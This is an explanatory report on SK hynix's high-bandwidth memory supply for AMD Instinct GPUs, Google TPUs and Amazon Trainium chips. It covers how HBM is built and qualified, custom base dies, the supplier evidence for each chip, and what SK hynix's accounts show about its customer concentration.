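# SK hynix's high-bandwidth memory supply to AMD, Google, Amazon and other makers of AI chips besides Nvidia

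## How high-bandwidth memory gets into an AI chip

SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip company, is one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), along with Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, and practically every AI accelerator (a processor for training and running AI models) now depends on it. Nvidia, which designs graphics processors (GPUs), is the best-known buyer. AMD needs HBM for its Instinct GPUs. Cloud companies also need it for the custom chips (ASICs) they design for their own data centres, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

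Customer concentration is how much a seller such as SK hynix depends on a few buyers, and supplier concentration is how much those buyers depend on a few sellers. Supplier concentration can stay high even as SK hynix gains customers.

### Why accelerators need it

An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so past a certain point adding arithmetic units doesn't make it faster. Engineers call this the memory wall. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the July prospectus for the company's American share offering, presents high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the way around it, because HBM moves data over a much wider connection than traditional memory does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* explains that where memory bandwidth is the limit, increasing it lets a language model produce more tokens (fragments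 of text) per second.

AI chips need memory capacity as well as speed. A language model keeps a "KV cache", a store of intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text, and the cache grows with every token. At a Taiwanese trade show in September 2026, Kim Ho-sik, who heads memory systems research at SK hynix, gave the example of a thousand AI agents, each holding about 32,000 tokens of context, which would need about 10.5 terabytes for the cache alone (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*, iNews24). That is about half of all the HBM in a Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's rack-sized system, and works out to roughly 320 kilobytes per token. The per-token figure varies a good deal with the design of the model, and Kim had a commercial interest in promoting memory, but the order of magnitude explains why accelerator designers want more HBM with each generation.

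### Building a stack

HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, the kind used as working memory in ordinary computers, on top of a base die, a logic chip that connects the stack to the processor. Stacks are usually named for the number of DRAM chips alone, so a "12-high" stack has twelve, plus the base die. To connect each layer to the ones above and below, the manufacturer makes microscopic holes through the silicon and runs vertical electrodes through them, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). SK hynix then fills the gaps between the chips with a liquid that hardens, protects the circuits and carries heat away better than the alternative, sheets of film.

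High-bandwidth memory gets most of its speed from the number of data lines in each stack. Stacks had 1,024 lines up to the HBM3E generation, and HBM4 doubled that to 2,048. SK hynix's next product, HBM4E, reaches 4 terabytes per second per stack, according to *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (Mujtaba, 2026). Spread over 2,048 lines, that is about 16 gigabits per second per line.

Thousands of lines are hard to run across a circuit board, so chip makers put the processor and its HBM stacks side by side in a single package, on a connecting layer with very fine wiring called an interposer. Kim estimated that moving data this way takes 2 to 3 picojoules per bit. At that rate, a stack running at a full 4 terabytes per second would use 64 to 96 watts on data movement alone. This is why SK hynix and others eventually want to stack memory directly on the processor, which Kim expects would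 take a tenth of the energy. Nobody can later replace the memory in a side-by-side package with another brand, as they could with a server's memory modules, so the choice of supplier is final for each finished chip.

SK hynix brought HBM3E to market in 2024 and is producing HBM4 in volume in 2026. According to Amir (2026), in *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, HBM4E should follow in 2027. For buyers, the most important change in HBM4 is the base die. SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E, but for HBM4 it uses a logic process at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies in its own factories. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies*, describes a different manufacturing path for each of the three makers.

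### How much memory a chip has

An accelerator's HBM capacity is a simple product:

**capacity = number of stacks × chips per stack × capacity per chip**

Memory makers rate single chips in gigabits (Gb), while accelerator makers quote total memory in gigabytes (GB), and a byte is eight bits. The 12-high HBM4E stack that SK hynix showed in June 2026 holds 48 GB, so each of its twelve chips holds 4 GB, or 32 Gb. A hypothetical accelerator with eight of these stacks would have 8 × 12 × 32 = 3,072 Gb of memory, or 384 GB.

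The same 96 memory chips could also make twelve 8-high stacks of 32 GB each. The total capacity is the same, but this takes twelve base dies instead of eight, and more assembly work. Some customers have been moving to shorter stacks. *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"* (권, 2026) reports that SK hynix attributed the shift to shortage on its earnings call of 28 October 2026. The company said that buyers who cannot get enough memory prefer shorter stacks because the same amount of DRAM then yields more stacks, and so more accelerators. Using higher-capacity chips makes up for much of the capacity each stack loses by having fewer layers. An accelerator's memory capacity can therefore depend as much on the supply available to its maker as on its engineers' preferences.

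### Who orders the memory

AMD and Nvidia design their GPUs, sell them under their own names and order the HBM that goes into them.

It is less clear who buys the memory for custom chips. The cloud company may order it and have it sent to whoever assembles the package. Or it may leave the purchase to a design partner such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek, which helps design the chip and gets it made. The cloud company then pays for the memory as part of the price of the finished chip. If Broadcom buys the stacks for a Google chip, SK hynix records a sale to Broadcom rather than Google, which makes it harder to trace whose chips use SK hynix's memory.

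SK hynix's public statements about its sales are fairly general. It told investors that its sales subsidiaries typically sell directly to customers and rely much less on distributors than they used to. It also described a strategy of diversifying "beyond traditional AI accelerator providers", with leading cloud companies as a target. By October it had long-term supply agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026).

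A contract between SK hynix and a cloud company is good evidence that the two deal directly, but weak evidence that the cloud company buys the HBM for its own accelerator. Cloud companies also buy enormous quantities of ordinary server memory, and SK hynix discussed its agreements in terms of DRAM and HBM together. The prospectus's account of direct sales and the number of agreements don't show who pays for the memory in a particular custom chip.

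SK hynix warned in the prospectus that when demand exceeds its capacity, it may have to choose among customers, product lines and end markets. It also said that demand had exceeded supply in recent quarters. So SK hynix first divides scarce memory among its customers, and each buyer then divides its share among its own products. A design partner with several cloud clients might have to choose between them, unless their contracts earmark the memory in advance.

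### Qualification

Before a stack can go into a product, the customer has to qualify it, which means testing and approving one supplier's memory for one particular chip. The companies keep their test lists private, but HBM4E shows the sequence reasonably well.

SK hynix says it works with customers from the earliest stages of product design, when the processor's needs and the memory stack's specifications are still open. It then builds samples. Chen (2026) reported in *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers* that the company displayed its 12-high HBM4E at the Computex trade fair at the start of June 2026 and was shipping samples to major customers within about two weeks.

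The customer then tests the samples. The pass marks are secret, but the customer can be expected to check whether the stack runs at its rated speed, whether heat escapes from the middle of the stack, and whether everything still works next to a hot processor. If the samples fail, the supplier may have to change the design or the process and submit new ones. In late October, more than four months after the samples went out, SK hynix said HBM4E development and qualification were proceeding smoothly on its customers' schedules, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"*.

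After approval, the supplier must still make the product in quantity, which depends on yield, the share of output that works. SK hynix has passed this stage with HBM4, reporting yields good enough to raise its original target. Its HBM4E products are due in 2027, and getting from first samples to market will take at least half a year, even though SK hynix has mass-produced HBM for longer than any other supplier.

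Certification can be slow even for an experienced DRAM maker. Samsung spent so long trying to get its HBM3 and HBM3E certified at Nvidia that TweakTown's *Samsung lands deal with NVIDIA for next-gen HBM4 memory* describes the wait as having "felt like forever".

An accelerator maker cannot switch memory suppliers quickly, because the new supplier's stacks have to qualify in that specific package and the supplier needs output to spare. If it has none, it must add capacity, and SK hynix says the wait for key manufacturing equipment is over a year when demand is high. SK hynix also tells investors that deep customisation creates "substantial switching costs". It has an interest in saying so, but Samsung's experience makes the claim believable. A buyer can protect itself by qualifying two or three suppliers ahead of time, so that it can move orders among them within whatever output each has left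 to sell.

### Custom HBM and the risk of being tied to one maker

Conventional HBM has a standard interface, defined by JEDEC, the industry's standards body. The memory controller, which manages reads and writes, sits on the processor. Stacks from different makers use the same interface, but they differ in quality and still need qualification.

In custom HBM, as SK hynix defines it, the base die takes over certain functions of the customer's GPU or ASIC. Moving the memory controller there, for instance, frees space on the processor for arithmetic. The switch to logic processes at HBM4 made this easier, since those processes suit complicated circuits better than memory processes do. Kim's proposal in Taiwan went further and put some of the computation itself in the base die. SK hynix's best-case figure for the resulting speed-up in running language models is 5.15 times.

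On the October call, SK hynix said that customer-specific HBM would become more important alongside the standard kind, and that it was working closely with major customers on projects. It did not name them. The statement is evidence of development work, which may not lead to orders. Two other sources hint at who might be involved. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) listed OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD among the companies pursuing custom HBM. In *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'* (박, 2026), Kim Joung-ho, an electrical engineer at the Korean university KAIST, says that designing memory is a different job with each of Nvidia, AMD and Google.

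Moving the memory controller into the base die could tie a chip to one supplier. Suppose Google moved its controller into a base die that SK hynix had designed around its own DRAM. The processor would no longer have a controller of its own, so it would not work with a standard Samsung stack. Samsung would have to develop an equivalent base die, match it to Samsung's DRAM and then start qualification, or Google would have to redesign the processor. Either would take far more work than testing another maker's standard part.

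But SK hynix plans to keep supplying standard HBM, and a chip designer who wants three bidders can leave the controller on the processor and accept the loss of space. A custom base die can also be a shared design, such as NVHBM, which Nvidia announced in August 2026 and several memory makers are to supply. Nvidia says NVHBM gives up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, uses 15% less power for the memory and frees up to 25% more area on the processor. Nvidia also says that sharing the design reduces the work of integrating and qualifying each supplier's memory. 박 reported that Nvidia had asked SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to have the base die produced on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. If that plan holds, customisation would make the three suppliers more interchangeable for chips that use NVHBM.

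A cloud company that adopted NVHBM could keep several memory suppliers but would depend more on Nvidia, which would defeat the purpose of designing its own chip if the aim was to need Nvidia less. NVHBM replaces JEDEC's wide bus with Nvidia's own interface, as Counterpoint Research notes, and Nvidia offers it only through NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' custom chips to Nvidia systems. The first partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit. Counterpoint Research expects NVHBM to appear first in Trainium4, but Amir reported that the customer had not specified a chip. In *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, Weng (2026) sees an attempt to extend Nvidia's hold from GPUs to the memory architecture of custom chips.

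Much therefore depends on who controls the base-die design. Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at KAIST whom 박 also interviewed, thinks the memory makers still mostly take the lead, with chip designers making requests. Yoon also thinks customers might eventually design most of the base die while the memory makers concentrate on the DRAM above it. SK hynix would have reason to dislike that outcome, but it could be the best protection available to AMD or Google, because they could take a design they owned to more than one memory maker. Samsung has been preparing for such requests. *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계* (권, 2026) reports that in September Samsung was keeping open the option of joining TSMC-made base dies to its own DRAM, though it had no firm contract to do so.

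## Which AMD, Google, Amazon and other chips use SK hynix memory

AMD's and Amazon's specifications list how much memory their accelerators have, but not who made it. Other evidence about the supplier varies a lot in quality. This section calls a supplier confirmed if the memory maker or chip designer has publicly named it, or if a laboratory has opened the chip and identified the memory. A supplier is only reported if a news outlet relies on unnamed sources, and estimated if an analyst has calculated or forecast who it is.

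According to several reports, Google's TPUs use SK hynix memory, and AMD has publicly credited SK hynix with help on its newest Instinct GPUs. However, Samsung is AMD's main memory supplier and may have overtaken SK hynix at Google during 2025. There is less evidence that SK hynix supplies memory for Amazon's chips, and that evidence is older.

This fits a division of the market that goes back some years. In its outlook for 2024, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce said SK hynix was the primary supplier for Nvidia's server GPUs, while Samsung concentrated on orders from other cloud companies.

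### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD and SK hynix developed the first generation of HBM together. It first reached the market in 2015 in an AMD graphics card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의*. By the time AMD was selling the MI300 series for AI, Samsung had become an important supplier. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found Samsung's HBM3 in AMD's MI300X. TrendForce's memory-market site DRAMeXchange reported that AMD had certified Samsung's HBM3 for the MI300 series by the first quarter of 2024.

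A teardown is among the strongest evidence of who supplied a chip's memory, but it covers only the units the laboratory opened. AMD could have used another maker's stacks in other MI300X units without changing the specification.

There is only weak evidence that the next chip, the MI325X, uses SK hynix memory. A 2024 Tom's Hardware headline, *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X*, linked the start of SK hynix's 12-high HBM3E production to that chip and to Nvidia's, but it did not report an order.

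The evidence for the MI350X and MI355X is better, and it points to Samsung. AMD gives the MI355X 288 GB of HBM3E in eight stacks. Each stack therefore holds 36 GB, or twelve 3 GB chips, which matches the 12-high HBM3E from Samsung and Micron that TrendForce described, citing Taiwanese and Korean newspapers. In an announcement of 18 March 2026, which AMD (2026) also published, Samsung called itself the "primary HBM3E partner" for both chips. This confirms that Samsung is a supplier and is consistent with Micron supplying a smaller share. Neither TrendForce nor Samsung mentions SK hynix, but they could easily have left out a supplier with a small share.

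#### The HBM4 generation

AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026. AMD lists it with 432 GB of HBM4 in twelve stacks and a total bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second. The MI355X uses eight stacks, so AMD would need 50% more stacks to sell the same number of GPUs. AMD's Helios rack, built around the new chip, holds 72 MI455Xs, or 864 stacks.

AMD needs about 7.6 gigabits per second from each data line to reach 23.3 terabytes per second across twelve stacks with 2,048 lines each. Samsung advertises up to 13 gigabits per second per line for its HBM4. AMD's much lower requirement should make it easier for a second maker to qualify, although heat and power use could still rule one out.

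Samsung seems most likely to have the largest share. In a memorandum of understanding announced in March, AMD and Samsung agreed to "align on primary HBM4 supply" for the MI455X. A memorandum normally records an intention, and the companies had apparently not signed a contract by July, when Digital Citizen's *AMD Nears Samsung HBM4 Supply Deal for Instinct MI455X* said they were close to a deal. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, had also expected Samsung to be the main HBM4 supplier for the MI450, the name AMD often uses for this generation.

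The best evidence that SK hynix is a supplier comes from AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, who visited Seoul on 7 October 2026. According to 권 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 韓 AI 생태계와 전방위 협력 확대...왜?*, Su told reporters that the MI450 and Helios were HBM4-based systems and that both Samsung and SK hynix had helped a great deal in developing and shipping them. She also called the work with both companies a multi-generation partnership.

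Su was speaking on the record for the buyer, but she didn't quite say that SK hynix's HBM4 is in the MI455X. Helios racks also contain AMD's EPYC server processors, which use ordinary DRAM, and some of SK hynix's support could have concerned that. Still, Su was talking about HBM4 systems, and 권 describes SK hynix as another of AMD's HBM suppliers. SK hynix therefore probably supplies some of the HBM4, though neither company has said how much.

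On the same day, Su reportedly met Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive. It was their first meeting in Korea, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성·SK 반도체 수장 연쇄 회동…HBM 동맹 강화* (2026) and 윤 and 임's *AMD 리사 수, 삼성전자-SK하이닉스 반도체 수장 만나..AI 협력 행보 강화* (2026). Neither article reported a supply agreement, and both described closer cooperation on HBM4 as a possibility, which suggests that SK hynix was not already known to have a large share of AMD's HBM supply.

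Su then spent more than three hours at Samsung. 권 and 황 thought it notable that Samsung got more time than SK hynix, and pointed out that much of SK hynix's HBM goes to Nvidia, while Samsung is courting several customers. But the length of a meeting is a poor guide to orders, and there was more to discuss at Samsung because it also makes logic chips under contract. Samsung reportedly hopes the memory relationship will bring it some of AMD's logic-chip orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. SK hynix can't make a comparable offer, since it uses TSMC even for its own HBM4 base dies.

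On its 3 November earnings call, AMD said that it had long-term agreements with some of its memory suppliers, but did not name them. 박 (2026), in *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*, infers that Samsung is the largest supplier, mainly from Su's spring meeting with Samsung's chairman. That seems right, given the memorandum, but AMD's statement leaves open whether SK hynix has such an agreement too. AMD would have good reason to want one, because it expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and says demand for its products still exceeds what it can supply.

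### Google's TPUs

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, uses HBM3E. Republic World (2025) reported in December that SK hynix was already supplying HBM3E for it, and that each TPU uses six to eight stacks. In *Samsung's HBM3E performance leap propels it to become primary supplier*, Fan names Samsung and SK hynix as Ironwood's suppliers. All this is reported rather than confirmed, but the accounts agree that both companies supply memory for the chip.

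Google gets the memory through Broadcom, its design partner, and the published estimates of supplier shares cover only memory supplied that way. If a second design partner buys memory for some of Google's TPUs, the estimates would not include those purchases.

Two estimates of the split appeared within days of each other:

- On 1 December 2025, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Supplies 60%+ of Google TPU HBM3E* (2025) relayed a report in Hankyung, a Korean business daily. It put Samsung's share of Google's HBM for the year above 60%.
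- On 3 December 2025, TrendForce's *Samsung HBM4 Reportedly Beats Expectations in Broadcom Test* (2025) relayed a report in Chosun Biz, another Korean outlet. In that version Samsung and SK hynix had supplied similar volumes, with Samsung perhaps slightly ahead.

Fan also gives the 60% figure but takes it from Hankyung (cited under its English name, the Korea Economic Daily), so Fan is not an independent source for it.

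SK hynix's share of Google's HBM is less than 40% in the first account and close to half in the second. The two reports may be measuring different things, such as orders and deliveries, or covering different months. The timing could make a large difference, because Hankyung also reported that SK hynix dominated orders in the first half of 2025 and that Samsung overtook it in the second half, after redesigning its DRAM to fix a heat problem.

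A made-up example shows how big such a swing would have to be. Suppose Google took equal amounts of memory in each half of the year, and SK hynix supplied 60% of it in the first half and Samsung the rest. To finish the year at 60%, Samsung would have needed to supply 80% in the second half. If Google took twice as much memory in the second half, Samsung would still have needed to supply 70% of it. People who checked the split in June and in November could therefore have correctly named different leaders.

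Chosun Biz attributed Samsung's gains to larger volumes at lower prices than SK hynix's. SK hynix was already Nvidia's main supplier and, according to Hankyung, said it would be difficult to increase HBM volumes for Google quickly. If so, SK hynix's smaller share was due at least partly to a lack of spare output, and not necessarily to Google's engineers preferring Samsung's memory. Micron was in an even weaker position, with about a third of the HBM wafer capacity of either Korean company, according to the Korean news agency Yonhap.

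#### The eighth generation

In April 2026 Google presented two new chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference (TechInsights, *Google Cloud Next ’26*, 2026). The reports about this generation's memory suppliers are forecasts from before the chips came out. An industry expert told Chosun Biz in December 2025 that the eighth generation would move to HBM4, and that Samsung would supply Google with more than twice as much memory in 2026 as in 2025. Samsung's HBM4 had reportedly exceeded Broadcom's initial targets in testing.

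SamMobile (2025), relaying another Korean report from the same week, put the increase at three times. It also said the HBM4 was for Ironwood and called the sixth generation Google's current TPU. This conflicts with the other accounts and is probably a mix-up of generations. SamMobile also reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had asked Samsung to supply HBM4 through 2028, but that Samsung had committed only through 2026. If so, the shorter commitment gave Broadcom a reason to keep SK hynix as a supplier.

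SK hynix appears to have since moved further in this direction. In August 2026, 李 wrote in *三星、SK海力士上半年资本开支大增 35%！英伟达未入三星前五大客户* that SK hynix was expanding supply for the AI chips that large technology companies design for themselves. But 李 does not say which chips, so the article doesn't show how much of the memory in the TPU 8t or 8i comes from SK hynix.

### Amazon's Trainium chips

Amazon buys its own HBM. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Amazon does this to lower its costs and predicts that it will become one of the largest HBM customers. A memory maker that supplies Trainium should therefore be selling to Amazon directly, whichever firm helps design the chip. That should make Amazon's suppliers easier to trace than Google's, but there is less reporting on them.

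Amazon's Trainium2 has 96 GB of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, which expected Amazon to use both HBM3 and HBM3E. The evidence for who supplies it is *Samsung and SK Hynix will both supply HBM3 for AWS Trainium 2*, a forecast Chiang and Lin published in December 2023, the month after Amazon announced the chip. The forecast covers only HBM3, so the HBM3E could have come from other makers. Amazon could also have changed the mix before volume production.

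*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Amazon made Trainium3 generally available and announced Trainium4 in December 2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Trainium3 with 144 GB of HBM3E and 4.9 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and Tom's Hardware reports that the memory is in four stacks. That makes 36 GB per stack, the same as in AMD's MI355X.

However, each of those stacks delivers about 1.2 terabytes per second in Amazon's Trainium3, against 1 terabyte per second in AMD's MI355X. Stacks that were good enough for AMD might therefore fail Amazon's tests, so the two companies may not share suppliers even though the memory has the same name and capacity. The specification doesn't show whether SK hynix supplies the memory for Trainium3.

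Counterpoint Research expects Trainium4 to use NVHBM, Nvidia's shared base-die design. If it does, SK hynix could compete with Samsung and Micron to supply the memory.

### What specifications and supply reports leave out

A chip's specification gives its number of memory stacks, but estimating SK hynix's sales also requires the number of chips sold and SK hynix's share of the stacks. A million MI455X GPUs, for example, would use twelve million stacks. SK hynix would supply 1.2 million of them at a 10% share and 4.8 million at 40%, and Su's remarks in Seoul are consistent with either share.

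Information on prices is also missing, and reports usually give one percentage without saying whether it refers to stacks, gigabytes or money. If Samsung sold Google 60% of the stacks at a price 20% below SK hynix's, and SK hynix sold the rest, Samsung would have about 55% of the revenue. Such differences could explain part of the disagreement over Google's split in 2025.

Memory that SK hynix sells to Broadcom could end up in chips for Google, Meta or OpenAI, so it is hard to tell from a report of a sale which company's chips will use it. SemiAnalysis expects Broadcom to rank second to Nvidia in HBM demand in 2027 because of Google's TPU and Meta's MTIA chips, with a smaller contribution from OpenAI's projects.

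Although SK hynix is a secondary supplier to AMD and Google, it earned 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the listing documents summarised by Lee (2026) in *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month*. Its position as a supplier for any one chip depends partly on how much output it has left after serving Nvidia.

The table sets out the supplier evidence for each chip.

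| Chip | Memory | Suppliers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | HBM3 | Samsung | Confirmed by TechInsights' teardown |
| AMD MI325X | HBM3E | SK hynix | Reported, in a headline about SK hynix's production; weak |
| AMD MI350X and MI355X | HBM3E; MI355X has 288 GB in 8 stacks | Samsung (primary), Micron | Samsung confirmed by its joint announcement with AMD; Micron reported |
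| AMD MI455X | HBM4, 432 GB in 12 stacks | Samsung (primary), SK hynix | Samsung confirmed by the March 2026 memorandum; AMD confirmed SK hynix's support, but not its share |
| Google Ironwood | HBM3E | Samsung, SK hynix | Both reported; estimates of Samsung's 2025 share run from about half to over 60% |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | HBM4, on a December 2025 forecast | Samsung, SK hynix | Estimated before Google presented the chips |
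| Amazon Trainium2 | HBM3 and HBM3E, 96 GB | Samsung, SK hynix | Reported in 2023 as a forecast, for HBM3 only |
| Amazon Trainium3 | HBM3E, 144 GB in 4 stacks | Not established | Amazon's specification covers the memory but not its maker |
| Amazon Trainium4 | NVHBM, on Counterpoint Research's forecast | Open to several makers | Estimated; no supplier established |

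## What SK hynix's accounts show about its customers

Accounting rules require SK hynix to disclose how much of its revenue comes from any customer that accounts for 10% or more of the total, but don't require it to name the customer. The accounts are therefore better evidence than supply reports of how much the biggest buyers spend, but they are a poor guide to what those buyers purchase.

SK hynix's largest customer made up 23.9% of its revenue in 2025, according to the company's July 2026 share prospectus. In the first quarter of 2026, its two largest customers made up 14.8% and 12.4%. SK hynix labelled them with the Korean equivalents of A and B in its half-year report, according to *SK하이닉스, 상반기 美 매출 84.6조…엔비디아 추정 고객 17.6조* (권, 2026). Customer A spent 17.61 trillion won (roughly $12 billion) in the first half, or 13.35% of revenue, and Customer B spent 17.19 trillion won, or 13.03%.

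### Who the two customers are

권 presumes that Customer A is Nvidia, and the trade press agrees (e.g. Wang, 2026, *SK hynix's No. 2 customer closes in on Nvidia in 1H26 sales*). This is a fairly safe guess, because SK hynix was already Nvidia's main HBM supplier in the first half of 2025, when Customer A spent 10.89 trillion won, and few other companies could have spent that much on memory in six months.

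The identity of Customer B, which passed the 10% mark for the first time in 2026, is much less certain. 권 reports that people in the industry think it is a large technology company such as Microsoft or Google, but no public evidence favours either.

If Customer B is Google, most of the money is probably for server memory and storage, since Google gets its TPU memory through Broadcom. 권 doesn't mention Amazon, which buys its own HBM.

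### How Nvidia's share has changed

*SK하이닉스, 美 매출 147조 돌파…엔비디아 매출만 35조* (조, November 2026) puts SK hynix's sales to Nvidia at 35 trillion won for the first nine months of 2026, about 15% of the 236.5 trillion won in total revenue that 권 and 박 give for the same period. Subtracting the half-year figure leaves at least 17.4 trillion won in sales to Nvidia for the third quarter, out of the 104.6 trillion won in revenue that SK hynix (2026) reported for that quarter.

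The table treats Customer A as Nvidia and assumes that it was also the unnamed largest customer of 2025. The figures for the second half of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 come from subtraction. The third-quarter figure is a range because the 35 trillion won is a round number.

| Period | Total revenue (trillion won) | Sales to presumed Nvidia (trillion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 39.9 | 10.9 | 27.3% |
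| Second half of 2025 | 57.3 | 12.3 | 21.5% |
| First half of 2026 | 131.9 | 17.6 | 13.35% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 | 17.4–18.4 | 17–18% |

Nvidia's share halved in a year and then partly recovered. Its spending rose throughout, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent about as much as in the previous two quarters combined.

The recovery coincided with the move to HBM4. SK hynix began supplying it in volume in the second quarter, and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'*, reports that shipments rose sharply in the third. Nvidia may also have been paying more for the same amount of memory. 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*, reports that higher memory prices are squeezing Nvidia's profits, and that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the fourth quarter.

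SK hynix still depends heavily on a few buyers. Customers A and B together made up 26.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Samsung's five largest customers made up about 25% of its revenue, according to 李, although Samsung also sells phones and appliances.

#### The second quarter

The first-quarter and half-year figures could also be used to calculate each customer's share for the second quarter, but SK hynix did not say in the prospectus's risk warning which customer had 14.8% in the first quarter and which had 12.4%. Nvidia was slightly ahead over the half-year, which fits either order.

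Revenue was 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter and 131.9 trillion in the half-year, which leaves 79.3 trillion for the second quarter. If Nvidia was the customer that accounted for 14.8% of first-quarter revenue, it spent 7.8 trillion won in that quarter. Subtracting this from its half-year total leaves 9.8 trillion for the second quarter, or 12.4% of that quarter's revenue. The other results come from the same calculation, which assumes that the two largest customers were the same companies in both quarters.

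| | Presumed Nvidia, first to second quarter | Customer B, first to second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| If Nvidia was the 14.8% customer | 14.8% → 12.4% | 12.4% → 13.4% |
| If Nvidia was the 12.4% customer | 12.4% → 14.0% | 14.8% → 11.9% |

One possibility is that Nvidia's share was still falling in the spring and Customer B overtook it then. The other is that Customer B was already the larger buyer in the winter and Nvidia began to recover as soon as HBM4 went into volume supply. The second fits the third-quarter rebound slightly better, but the published totals are consistent with both. The two sets of figures for early 2026 are therefore not enough to infer a trend away from Nvidia.

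### Dearer ordinary memory

Nvidia's share of SK hynix's revenue fell in the first half of 2026 because sales to other customers grew faster. Sales to the customer presumed to be Nvidia rose 61.7% from a year earlier, while total revenue rose 230.8%. Sales to all other customers therefore almost quadrupled, from 29.0 trillion to 114.3 trillion won.

Most of what SK hynix makes isn't HBM, so a rise in the price of ordinary memory would reduce Nvidia's share of SK hynix's revenue even if every customer bought what it had bought before. A fall in that share therefore doesn't by itself show that SK hynix's HBM now goes to a wider range of companies.

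Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*, a journalist's analysis, estimates that HBM made up about 40% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue in 2025. DRAM was 77% of total revenue, so HBM was about 31% of the total. Nvidia accounted for 24% of total revenue. If all of that was for HBM, Nvidia bought about 77% of SK hynix's HBM by value.

Now let the price of everything except HBM rise to 2.2 times its old level, with no change in volumes or buyers:

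**new total = 31 + (69 × 2.2) ≈ 183**

**Nvidia's share = 24 ÷ 183 ≈ 13%**

Nvidia's share of revenue falls from 24% to 13%, almost exactly as it did in SK hynix's accounts, but Nvidia still buys 77% of the HBM.

The 40% estimate used in this example is rough. Culpium also estimates that HBM made up 8% of the DRAM bits SK hynix shipped in 2025 and sold for five times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM. Those two numbers would make HBM only about 30% of DRAM revenue, and a 40% share would require a price per bit nearly eight times that of ordinary DRAM. The 40% figure fits the accounts better, because at 30% SK hynix's entire HBM revenue would have been slightly less than its largest customer spent.

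Prices rose by about as much as the example requires. In the prospectus, SK hynix gave approximate quarterly changes in its average DRAM price, including an increase of around 65% in the first quarter of 2026. Multiplying the changes together puts the average price in that quarter at about 2.2 times its level a year earlier. The number of bits sold rose by a little under 40% over the same year, and did not rise in the first quarter of 2026.

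A shift in sales toward HBM can't be the main reason the average price jumped in early 2026. The average covers both HBM and ordinary DRAM, so selling a larger proportion of HBM would also raise it. But with total bits flat and prices unchanged, HBM's share of bits would have had to rise from 8% to about 23% to raise the average by 65%. SK hynix could hardly have added that much HBM capacity in three months.

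HBM prices probably rose more slowly than ordinary DRAM prices, at least at first, because a price agreed in advance can't follow a sudden rise in the market. SK hynix was already negotiating 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers in July 2026, according to 권, and had finished by late October. For its products in general, SK hynix says it typically agrees prices at the time of purchase, taking account of market conditions.

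Sales by region also suggest that the cause was a general rise in memory spending. SK hynix's revenue in China was 4.4 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Its US revenue excluding Nvidia was about 4.0 times as high, assuming that all of Nvidia's purchases count as US sales. If HBM for Google's and Amazon's chips had been the main source of growth, US revenue should have grown faster than Chinese revenue. This is only indirect evidence, since Chinese demand could have surged for other reasons.

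### Sales for cloud companies' own chips

李, drawing on Korean press reports, attributes the fall in Nvidia's share to SK hynix's growing sales of memory for custom chips, and thinks Nvidia matters as much as before. 李 also expected Nvidia's share to recover in the second half of 2026 as SK hynix supplied HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and the third-quarter figures support that forecast.

Customer B's growth is the best support for this explanation in the accounts. SK hynix had only one customer above 10% of revenue in the first half of 2025, so Customer B spent less than 4.0 trillion won then. A year later it spent at least 4.3 times as much, while all customers other than Nvidia and Customer B together spent at most 3.9 times as much. An equal price rise for everyone wouldn't produce that difference, so Customer B must have bought more memory, switched to more expensive kinds or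 faced steeper price rises than the others.

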